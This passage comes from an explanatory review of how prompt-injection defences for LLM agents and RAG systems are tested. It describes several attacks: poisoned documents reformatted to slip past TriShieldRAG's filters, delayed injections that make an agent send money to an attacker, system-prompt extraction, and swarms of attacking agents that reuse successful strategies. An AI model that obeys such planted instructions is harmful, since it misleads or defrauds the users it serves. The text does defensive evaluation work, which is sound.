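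PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on that agent near zero, but only Progent, which limits the agent's access to tools, kept it there when the attacks were adapted. PIGuard's 28% is well below the 71% in the stronger test, but the two tests used different agents and cases as well as different attackers.

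Attacks also worked far more often when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained than when the user named the action. A customer who asks the retailer's assistant what to do next gives the retrieved documents just as much influence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one, using AgentDojo. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The rise was 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged 15.8 points over the two models.

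However, they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable. A defence with a 5% ASR on the full set lets through 21 cases. If all 21 were among the 40, the same fixed attacks would have an ASR of 52.5% on those 40, without any adaptation. The direction of the result agrees with the other studies, but the size of the gap is unreliable. HARD's shrinking lead over hand-written defences is cleaner evidence of the same effect.

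### A RAG defence that lost all its protection

The clearest RAG example is the preprint *TriShieldRAG* (2026), in which Mohanty, Patel and colleagues built a three-layer defence and tested it against the documents released with *PoisonedRAG*, five for each of 100 questions. These documents plant false facts rather than instructions. The system retrieved five documents per question from the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA collections.

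The first layer blocks documents that look suspicious on their own. The second scores the remaining documents for trust and drops those with the lowest scores. The third gives the rest to three models from different companies and takes a vote.

| Collection and system | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, undefended | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
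| HotpotQA, undefended | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA, TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

After reading how the first layer worked, the adaptive attacker changed only the documents' formatting, making no queries and writing no new false claims. This weakened the attack against the undefended system, probably because the documents matched the questions less closely. On Natural Questions, the undefended ASR fell by 23 points while the defended ASR rose by 61, so a generally stronger attack can't explain the overfitting.

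#### How the filters came to favour poisoned documents

The first layer blocked documents with a suspicion score of 0.5 or more. Every document in the fixed attack scored exactly 0.5, entirely because of one check that looked for the target question word for word. The reformatted documents no longer contained the question, so their scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31, and all 500 passed.

The second layer computed trust as follows:

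trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The consistency score measures how many words a document shares with the others retrieved for the same question. Mohanty and colleagues expected it to favour genuine documents as long as they were in the majority. But the poisoned documents all supported the same false claim in similar words, which raised their scores. They outscored the genuine documents once they made up 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Relevance didn't protect against the attack either, because an attacker writes documents to match the question.

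The source score partly hid this problem. The test software labelled the planted documents as poisoned, which gave genuine documents a 0.18-point advantage in trust. A real system wouldn't have that label. Even with it, when four of the five documents were poisoned, a poisoned document ranked first for 32% of the questions in Natural Questions and 63% of those in HotpotQA. A random order would put a poisoned document first 80% of the time, so the label still helped.

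In the third layer, the three models read the same documents and voted. If they disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted third of the documents, retrieved again and held a second vote. But the same false evidence could mislead all three models. When every document was poisoned, their average agreement was 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

Mohanty and colleagues argue that this step made matters worse on Natural Questions by discarding genuine evidence, but their own counts don't support this well. In a controlled test, the step discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 questions when no documents were poisoned, but on none when at least three of the five were poisoned. The vote may be a better explanation, because two smaller models sometimes outvoted Claude when it gave the right answer. The undefended system used a single model, so the two systems differed in their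 models as well as in the defence.

The evidence that TriShieldRAG does harm is weak, because the six-point increase comes from four runs on the same 100 questions and HotpotQA showed no increase. The evidence that it gives no protection against this attacker is much stronger, since that result holds on both collections.

An automated search using the fixed attack would have kept all three layers, although the first stopped the poisoned documents on 99 of 100 Natural Questions questions and left almost nothing for the other two to stop. Switching off the first layer during development would have exposed the problem before any attacker did.

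### Two defences that held

Progent checks each of an agent's tool calls against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. Code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and can update them as the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues independently tested Progent on three AgentDojo suites with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the whole test three times.

| Condition | ASR | Utility under attack |
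|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack was a single hand-written template aimed at the model that updates the rules. The researchers did not revise it after seeing results, and they suggest that its wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it. They never ran it on the undefended agent, so the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. One of the three suites had an ASR of zero in every condition, even without a defence.

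*AutoDojo* found that Progent held up against repeatedly revised attacks, which is better evidence, though the attacker was of modest strength. Neither result rules out an attack that uses only actions the rules allow. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent-security tools, name such an attack as the next thing to test. Like other checks on actions, Progent would do little to protect an assistant that only writes answers.

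The other defence is an output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. In the preprint *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a system prompt and had a second model try to extract them by talking to the assistant directly. They made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. The filter alone and a combination of all the defences each faced three runs of 5,000 attacks and leaked nothing. The paper gives the total as 15,000, although six such runs would make 30,000.

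The way the researchers counted leaks nearly guarantees that result. They searched each reply for the secrets, the assistant's name or long passages of the system prompt, which is almost the same check the filter makes. A reply that gave away a secret in an altered form could pass the filter and go uncounted. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for testing AI systems.

The filter works because the operator knows exactly which strings to protect. The retailer could write a similar rule that blocks links to other websites. This would stop the phishing link in the forum post, but not the false claim about a ninety-day return period.

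### How the budget changes the verdict

Deep and colleagues tested each defence for 25 rounds of ten attacks, then for up to 500 rounds. They scored leaks from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.9 or more as critical. After 25 rounds, no defence had a critical leak, but every defence without an output filter had leaked something. The results were different in the longer runs.

| Defence | Attacks before a critical leak |
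|---|---|
| Screening of user messages | about 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | about 490 |
| Tags around user messages | about 840 |
| Stated priority for the system prompt | about 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | about 2,770 |
| Output filter | none in 5,000 |

An evaluator who stopped at 250 attacks and counted only critical leaks would have passed all six. The leaks also came with little warning. Scores typically stayed near zero for many rounds, then jumped above 0.9 in a single round. The exact order is uncertain because a lucky attack could end a run early.

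Combining the defences made a large difference even without the filter. The combination leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst leak scored only 0.1. Deep and colleagues' conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is true of the five they tested separately, but the combination had no critical leak within the same budget.

#### Current models against a team of attackers

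In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind technical report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested current models with larger attack budgets. They had 16 agents work together on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and each could test 20 injections, for a total of 320 per scenario. The attack succeeded if the target model called an unrelated tool with the right arguments.

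The table shows how often the attackers succeeded when either Gemini 3.8 Flash or the stronger Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents.

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
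| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon looks perfectly robust against the weaker attacker with 150 tries, but the stronger attacker succeeds in 34% of the scenarios when given the full budget. The stronger attacker's success rate was 13% after 150 tries, and it would have risen to only about 26% if the extra tries had helped by chance alone, at the same rate as the first 150. The higher result suggests that the attacking agents were learning as they went.

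They also learned from one scenario to the next. In another test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies and succeeded in 65% of scenarios, with 150 tries at each. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%. A limit on tries per scenario therefore understates what an attacker can do over many scenarios.

These figures are for models without their surrounding defences, which the researchers switched off for Gemini. The attackers' goals were also harmless, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring request, and a model might be more likely to refuse a request to send money. In a small test with Gemini 3.6 Flash's surrounding defences on, a team run by GLM-5.3 succeeded in six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. The attacker, goals, defences and budget all changed, so this test doesn't show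 how much the surrounding defences helped.

### Would a real attacker get that many tries?

*The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately assumes an attacker with a lot of computing power. It argues that a defence which a cluster of GPUs can break in a day is not secure in the way encryption is. This is the right standard for a claim that a defence is robust. An operator choosing between imperfect defences also needs to know how many tries a likely attacker will get.

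The retailer's assistant is fairly exposed, because a stranger can post on the forum, wait for the software to index the post, ask the assistant about returns and read the answer. If each account can make five posts a day, 150 tries take one account 30 days, or ten accounts three days. The retailer can slow the attacker by limiting posts or delaying the indexing of posts from new accounts.

An assistant that reads a company's internal email gives an outside attacker much less feedback. The attacker may learn only that an attack worked, for example when a payment arrives. *AutoDojo* assumes roughly this much feedback, and its attacker still succeeded against several defences.

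Attackers can also download an open detector such as PIGuard and test attacks on it without the operator noticing. Attacks developed this way may fail on the real system. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected in a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. But the TriShieldRAG attacker did not need to test attacks first, so limiting queries does not protect against an attacker who already knows the weak point.

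### What an adaptive test should report

A useful report includes the ASR at several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 300 tries per case, so that operators can find the figure closest to their situation. It also states which model wrote the attacks, what the attacker knew, what feedback the attacker received and whether successful strategies carried over between cases.

As in a fixed test, evaluators should also run the same attack on the undefended system, using the same cases, and report both benign utility and utility under attack.

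An evaluator should also confirm that the attack does what it is meant to do. Mohanty and colleagues' software ran the adaptive test only once every planted document had passed the first layer. If the attack had then failed, they would have known that a later layer had stopped it.

Automated attackers can exploit the scoring rule as well as the defence. During the tests of StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. An attack can also succeed by chance, because a model may respond differently to the same text. One that works once in 300 tries may not work again, so the evaluator should rerun each successful attack several times and report how often it succeeds.

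## Can a search produce defences that hold against new attacks?

Once a search's candidate defences stop every attack on a fixed list, the list can't show how to improve them further. Several research groups have therefore added an attacker that writes new attacks against the current defence during the search, which uses the successful ones to improve the defence. Defences built this way usually do better against unfamiliar attacks than defences built from a fixed list. It is hard to say how much better, because the attacks in most of the tests still share something with those in the search, such as the benchmark's tasks or the model that wrote them.

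### Evolving a harness and its attacks together

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang and colleagues searched over whole harness programs in this way. They ran the search mainly on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the protected agent and GPT-5 writing both the harnesses and the attacks.

The search begins with AgentDyn's own attacks. At each step, the program chooses an existing harness as a parent. GPT-5 reads the parent's code and the records of its successes and failures, then writes one modified version. Only harnesses that meet the 80% utility minimum described earlier can become parents. The others stay on file so that GPT-5 can learn from them.

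The program allows for luck when it chooses a parent. If a harness succeeded in s of n cases, the program draws a plausible value for its true success rate from the distribution

Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

The program does this for every measure and every eligible harness, finds which harnesses would be on the Pareto front if the drawn values were correct, and picks one of those at random. For a harness that completed 28 of 60 clean tasks, the draws average 47%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. A harness that completed 27 would draw the higher value about 43% of the time, so a difference of one task rarely rules it out. Draws for attack success vary much less because they are based on 560 cases. But those cases come from only 28 attacker goals and one template, so the draws vary less than they should.

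After 128 attempts, this method had found a harness with a 9.3% ASR. In the same number of attempts, choosing parents at random from all eligible harnesses reached 19.1%, and building each harness on the last one reached 28.0%.

The search for new attacks starts from cases in which a harness completed the user's task and resisted the planted instruction. GPT-5 rewrites only the planted text, and the program keeps the new version only if the attack succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task. For the retailer, the assistant would have to give both the correct return period and the phishing link. A customer would have less reason to distrust that answer than a wrong one. In 82 of the 101 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's task. When the researchers replayed those 82 on four harnesses, 43 worked against all four.

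A second harness search then continues from the first. It also aims to reduce how often the 82 new attacks succeed, and a parent must also keep completing the users' tasks under those attacks.

The harness that Wang and colleagues selected let through 17 of AgentDyn's 560 attacks, compared with 282 for the initial harness. Benign utility rose from 27 to 28 of 60 tasks, and utility under attack rose from 202 to 219 of 560.

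One measure, validator utility, got worse, falling from 28 of 28 to 25 of 28. It is the share of attacker goals that the agent carries out when the user openly asks for them, so the drop suggests that the harness sometimes blocks actions the user wants. Similarly, a rule that removes every outside link from the retailer's answers would remove the courier's tracking link even when a customer asks for it. With only 28 requests, the 95% interval for the lower score runs from 73% to 96%.

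#### Were the reported attacks new to the search?

The search scored every eligible harness on all 560 attacks, used the scores to choose parents, and showed records of the runs to GPT-5. The 3.0% ASR is therefore a development score, measured on the same attacks that guided the search. Lucky selection alone could hardly explain a fall of 47 points, but the harness may have adapted to AgentDyn's one template and 28 goals. The researchers checked the code for benchmark names and copied attack text, but this would catch only the crudest overfitting.

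They also moved a harness from this search, unchanged, to a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With the harness, 5 of the 560 attacks succeeded, compared with 180 without it, so its protection is not specific to GPT-4o-mini. However, the attacks were the same as before.

Of the 82 generated attacks, 58 succeeded against the initial harness on Qwen and 15 against the evolved one. That is a 74% reduction, compared with 97% on the benchmark's attacks, even though the second search had used both sets. The evolved harness's ASR was 18.3% (95% interval 11% to 28%) on the generated attacks and 0.9% on the benchmark. GPT-5 wrote the generated attacks to beat harnesses from the same search, so they should be harder than average, but a real attacker would also try to write harder attacks.

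#### Did the new attacks help?

Wang and colleagues ran a control search from the same starting point, with the same limit of 128 further harnesses but without the new attacks. The search with the new attacks produced 37 eligible harnesses, and the control produced 38. Four of the 37 let through 32 or fewer of the 560 attacks, compared with one of the 38. If all these harnesses were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a fifth of the time.

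The researchers emphasise a more striking comparison, limited to harnesses that matched the winner on all three measures of utility. The best of these from the search that included the new attacks let through 17 attacks, while the best from the control search, which left them out, let through 146. But the winner came from the first search, so the control had to match utility scores which that search had produced. A standard fixed before both searches would have been fairer.

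Another comparison replaced the 82 attacks with 82 that software generated from fixed rules. That search also reached a 3.0% ASR on the benchmark, though its harness had lower utility on all three measures. Adding attacks may therefore matter more for ASR than adapting them to the defence.

On Agent-SafetyBench, a test of unsafe behaviour in general, the same approach achieved much less. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, and its helpfulness on legitimate requests fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

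### Testing on attacks that other people wrote

In the preprint *AEGIS*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) evolved a much simpler defence, a prompt that asks a language model whether a student's essay contains an attempt to manipulate an automated grader. The search alternates between improving the attacks and improving the defence. While the defence stays fixed, a model reads the attacks that failed, writes advice on improving them and edits them accordingly. The best attack then stays fixed while the same procedure improves the detection prompt. Each detection prompt's score gives equal weight to the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless essays it lets through.

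The search used 50 essays written by GPT, 40 for training and 10 for choosing between prompts. The test used 143 manipulated essays that students submitted for a university course, and 100 harmless ones from the same course. This is a better held-out test than the one in *Evolution Under Fire*, because the students wrote their attacks without using the search's attack generator.

| Detection prompt | Attacks caught | Harmless essays passed |
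|---|---|---|
| Start of the search | 8% | 99% |
| After 2 rounds | 75% | 88% |
| After 8 rounds | 84% | 88% |
| Hand-written prompt | 64% | 91% |

The comparison with the hand-written prompt is probably too favourable to AEGIS. The students' attacks had all earned full marks and evaded the course's own defence, and the hand-written prompt was adapted from the detection prompt published with that course. Any prompt resembling the course's defence would be at a disadvantage against attacks selected for evading it.

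Some of the improvement also came from flagging text more readily. By the eighth round, the prompt told the model to report an attack whenever the writer's intent was ambiguous, and the model wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless essays. At that rate, a RAG system that checked five passages for each question would flag at least one harmless passage in nearly half of its questions.

When Liu and colleagues trained the defender against a fixed set of attacks, it overfitted quickly and caught fewer of the students' attacks. This result supports evolving the attacks and the defender together, but they did not test the final defence against an attacker who adapted to it. The reported success rates of up to 100% for the evolved attacks were measured against the hand-written prompt.

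The detection prompt also worked better on some models than others. AEGIS developed it with GPT-4.1-mini, where it caught 84% of the attacks. It caught 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. A new search run on Flash-Lite reached 89% in four rounds, so the model's limits don't fully explain the 39%. An operator who changes models should therefore test the defence again.

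### Searching for attacks that take effect late

Planted instructions usually call for an action unrelated to the user's task, which makes them easier to notice. In the preprint *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful action looked like a later step in the task.

The attackers' goals did not change, but all three defences tested did worse. The ASR rose from 6.2% to 20.8% with Meta SecAlign, from 14.6% to 33.3% with PIGuard, and from 8.3% to 54.2% with TSGuard, which checks each of the agent's steps.

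CoDeL searches for attacks like these and fine-tunes the agent's model to resist them. In one attack it found, a notice about a rent increase contains a false correction. The agent updates the rent payment as the user asked, then also sends €50 to the attacker to settle supposed arrears.

For each user task, CoDeL builds a tree whose branches represent when the agent reads the planted text, the method of attack and the exact wording. At each branching point, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

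(successes / attempts) × delay + 1.414 × √(ln(parent's attempts) / attempts)

Delay measures how long the agent behaves normally after reading the planted text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first part of the formula is higher for attacks that succeed and take effect late, and the second is higher for branches that the program has rarely tried. Suppose the parent has had 40 attempts. A branch with six successes in ten attempts and a delay of 0.5 scores 1.16. A branch with one success in two attempts and a delay of 0.2 scores 2.02, so the program explores it next.

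After each round of attacks, reinforcement learning updates the model with separate rewards for safety and for progress on the user's task. Resisting an attack earns 2 points and obeying one costs 8. Advancing the task earns 1.2 points and wasting a step costs 2.5. The model therefore gets 3.2 points for a useful, safe step, −10.5 for obeying an attack and −0.5 for stopping without doing anything. If p is the probability that an instruction is an attack, acting on it and stopping have equal value when

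3.2(1 − p) − 10.5p = −0.5

which gives p = 27%. The model should act on an instruction that is less likely than that to be an attack, and otherwise decline. The choice of rewards is thus another way of setting the weight between attacks and refusals.

Yang and colleagues split AgentDojo by user request, so the test used new requests but could repeat the attackers' goals and methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, CoDeL cut the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%, while benign utility rose from 63.2% to 77.9%.

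They also trained a version on AgentDojo's fixed attacks alone. By the end of training, none of those attacks succeeded, but the ASR on the test set was 9.7%. The version trained with new attacks in every round had a higher ASR in the last training round (3.2%) but a lower one on the test set (4.2%). The difference on the test set may come from only a few cases, since 4.2% and many of the other percentages match whole numbers out of 118. On a set of that size, the two versions would differ by about six successful attacks.

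For a harder test, Yang and colleagues used two attack generators from other research groups, AutoDojo and ASPI, without retraining the model. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against CoDeL and 18.9% against Meta SecAlign, while ASPI's succeeded 12.4% and 17.5% of the time. CoDeL kept its advantage against both generators, but attacks succeeded against it two to three times as often as in the original test. Both generators use AgentDojo's tasks and tools, so the results are good evidence about attacks with new wording but weaker evidence about attacks in new applications.

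A third test set, LatentDojo, is less independent. It contains 132 attacks that CoDeL's own attacker generated in a run where the defending model never changed. The tested model had not trained on those attacks, but it had trained against the same attack generator.

### Training on answers that are nearly right

*LocalAlign*, a paper by Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) for the ACM security conference CCS, describes an approach that takes less compute. Its attack generator follows a fixed procedure and does not adapt as the defence improves.

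LocalAlign starts from a weakness in Meta SecAlign's training examples. In one example, the user asks whether a forecast is sunny, the correct answer is "True", and the planted instruction is to do a multiplication whose answer is 98. A model can learn to reject 98 because it is obviously out of place. LocalAlign instead has the model write an instruction that fits the same task and data but leads to a different answer. In this example, the instruction might be to say whether the forecast suggests rain, which gives "False". Training then teaches the model to prefer "True", with extra weight on examples where the wrong answer is almost as likely as the right one.

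The table shows ASRs for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure is for the most successful of five standard attack templates. AlpacaFarm resembles the training data, while the other datasets have new tasks and attacker goals. In the last two rows, the attacker also imitates the markers that separate instructions from data.

| Test | No defence | Meta SecAlign | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 89.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
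| Qasper (research papers) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 7.0% |
| HotpotQA (retrieved passages) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Qasper, imitated markers | 87.0% | 56.0% | 9.0% |
| HotpotQA, imitated markers | 78.0% | 55.0% | 23.0% |

The two defences look almost equally good on familiar data. But Meta SecAlign's attack success rate (ASR) is about 44 points higher on Qasper than on AlpacaFarm, while LocalAlign's is 7 points higher. Without a defence, the ASR is slightly lower on Qasper, so stronger attacks can't explain the difference.

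Gong and colleagues then trained with the standard fixed targets instead of the generated examples, keeping the rest of the method. The ASR rose from 7% to 27% on Qasper, from 8% to 24% on HotpotQA and from 0% to 21.5% on InjecAgent. This is the clearest evidence that generated attacks can improve a defence on data it was not trained on.

The exact figures may still be too low. Gong and colleagues compared versions of their weighting formula on the same datasets, and two intermediate versions did no better overall than standard training. Only the final version reached 8% and 7%. If they used those results to choose the formula, the figures are partly development scores.

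Models defended with LocalAlign lose some general ability, although the paper describes their utility as comparable to that of the original model. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark, fell from 56.7% to 49.4% on Qwen3-4B, and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 80.3% to 73.9% on Llama. Most of each drop was already present with Meta SecAlign, which LocalAlign starts from.

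A RAG operator would still need a defence against false claims. On three collections of questions with planted misinformation, the average ASR was 60.0% without a defence, 57.6% with Meta SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs automated attackers against successive versions of Gemini and fine-tunes the model to ignore the injections they produce. Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model in Kurakin and colleagues' test, but that test can't separate the effect of adversarial training from the effects of other differences between the models.

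### Overfitting to the attack generator

An attack generator can produce unlimited attacks that cover only a narrow range. Its attacks may rely mostly on certain phrases, goals or tricks, and a defence can get better at stopping those without getting much better at stopping others. The search then overfits to the generator much as it would to a fixed list of attacks, except that testing on new attacks from the same generator would not expose the problem.

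The attack generators described here are all limited in this way. GPT-5 writes both the attacks and the defences in *Evolution Under Fire*, GPT-4.1-mini does so in AEGIS, and LocalAlign generates attacks with the model it is training. The defences may also miss attacks that the model doesn't generate. CoDeL uses a separate attacking model, but starts it with 20 hand-written patterns and rewards delayed attacks.

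*Evolution Under Fire* narrows the range of new attacks further by keeping an attack only if the agent completes the user's task. This rule excludes any attack that makes a system refuse to answer, which is the aim of several methods in Zhang and colleagues' RAG benchmark.

An evaluator can measure this overfitting with a second, independent attack generator. The evaluator runs one search against generator A and another against generator B, then tests both resulting defences on fresh attacks from each generator. The figures below are invented.

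| Defence | ASR, generator A | ASR, generator B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Searched against A | 5% | 25% |
| Searched against B | 22% | 6% |

The defence found by searching against A does 20 points worse on B's attacks. The undefended system is equally vulnerable to both, so B's attacks are not stronger in general, and the last row shows that a search can find a defence against them. Most of the 20 points must therefore come from the choice of generator. If the defence searched against A had let through only 7% of B's attacks, the evaluator could conclude that it worked against something the two generators have in common.

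Wang and colleagues came close to this test when they compared their rule-made attacks with attacks written by GPT-5. Harnesses searched against GPT-5's attacks did as well on the rule-made attacks as harnesses searched against the rule-made attacks themselves. On GPT-5's attacks, harnesses searched against the rule-made attacks had a higher median ASR than those searched against GPT-5's. Defences found with the broader generator therefore carried over to the narrower generator's attacks, but both sets of attacks used the same tasks and attacker goals.

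To be useful, a second generator should differ from the first in its starting patterns, attacker goals and rule for deciding which attacks to keep, as well as its underlying model. Nobody should use its results to revise the defence. Attacks written by people, such as the student essays in AEGIS or the contest entries in LLMail-Inject, can also serve as this second source. To estimate the ASR against an adaptive attacker, the second generator would also have to revise its attacks in response to the finished defence.

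Such a search need not be prohibitively expensive. A full CoDeL run took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, but the roughly 2,000 calls to the attacking model cost only about $20.

### Defences that do not have to recognise an attack

Some defences restrict what planted text can do, regardless of its wording. ROPE, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, lets an agent use a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if that value came from the user, a source the user authorised or a trusted record. A language model decides which sources the user's request authorises, and ordinary code enforces that decision.

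The table compares ROPE with other defences on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. AgentWatcher finds the parts of the prompt that most influenced an action and uses a trained monitor to judge them. The generated attacks are the 82 from *Evolution Under Fire*.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR, AgentDyn | ASR, generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 60.9% | 32.1% | 70.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 70.0% | 66.6% | 17.3% | 50.0% |
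| Evolved harness | 65.0% | 63.4% | 0.9% | 18.3% |
| AgentWatcher | 45.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| ROPE | 45.0% | 46.1% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On AgentDyn's own attacks, the evolved harness beats ROPE on both security and utility. On the generated attacks, the harness's ASR is about 15 points higher. ROPE's ASR hardly changes between the two sets, as expected of a rule based on where a value came from. But GPT-5 wrote the generated attacks to beat evolved harnesses, so ROPE's 3.7% ASR on them does not show how it would do against an attacker who had studied it.

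ROPE lowers benign utility by 23 points compared with no defence, while the evolved harness lowers it by 3. The evolved harness is the better choice for an operator who expects mostly crude attacks. An operator who expects attackers to study the system may prefer ROPE, if users can tolerate more failed tasks.

An assistant that only answers questions has no payment to check, but it can limit how much influence any one document has. Suppose the retailer's system answers the customer's question separately from each of ten retrieved passages, then gives the most common answer. If the leading answer has a votes and the next has b, an attacker who replaces k passages can take at most k votes from the leader and add k to a rival. The leading answer is safe if

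a − b > 2k

If seven passages give the answer "thirty days", one gives a different answer and two give none, "thirty days" leads by six votes. The attacker can't change the result by replacing two passages, however the replacements are worded.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) develops a related idea for web search. Its method looks for the largest set of retrieved documents that do not contradict one another, and favours more reliable documents, such as those the search engine ranked higher. The paper proves that the method is robust if the attacker controls only a limited number of the retrieved documents.

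Such guarantees depend on that limit. In Mohanty and colleagues' work, the attacker planted five documents for each question and the system retrieved five, so the planted documents could sometimes fill every place. The retailer would have to enforce the limit in other ways, for example by retrieving at most one forum post per question.

Voting also assumes that a single passage can answer the question. KeywordAgg, which works in a similar way, halved the ASR on Natural Questions in Dahal and Xiong's test but made almost no difference on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from several passages. A vote will also reject a true answer that only one document contains. If the retailer changes its return period but updates only one policy page, the assistant will keep giving customers the old period until the retailer updates the other pages.
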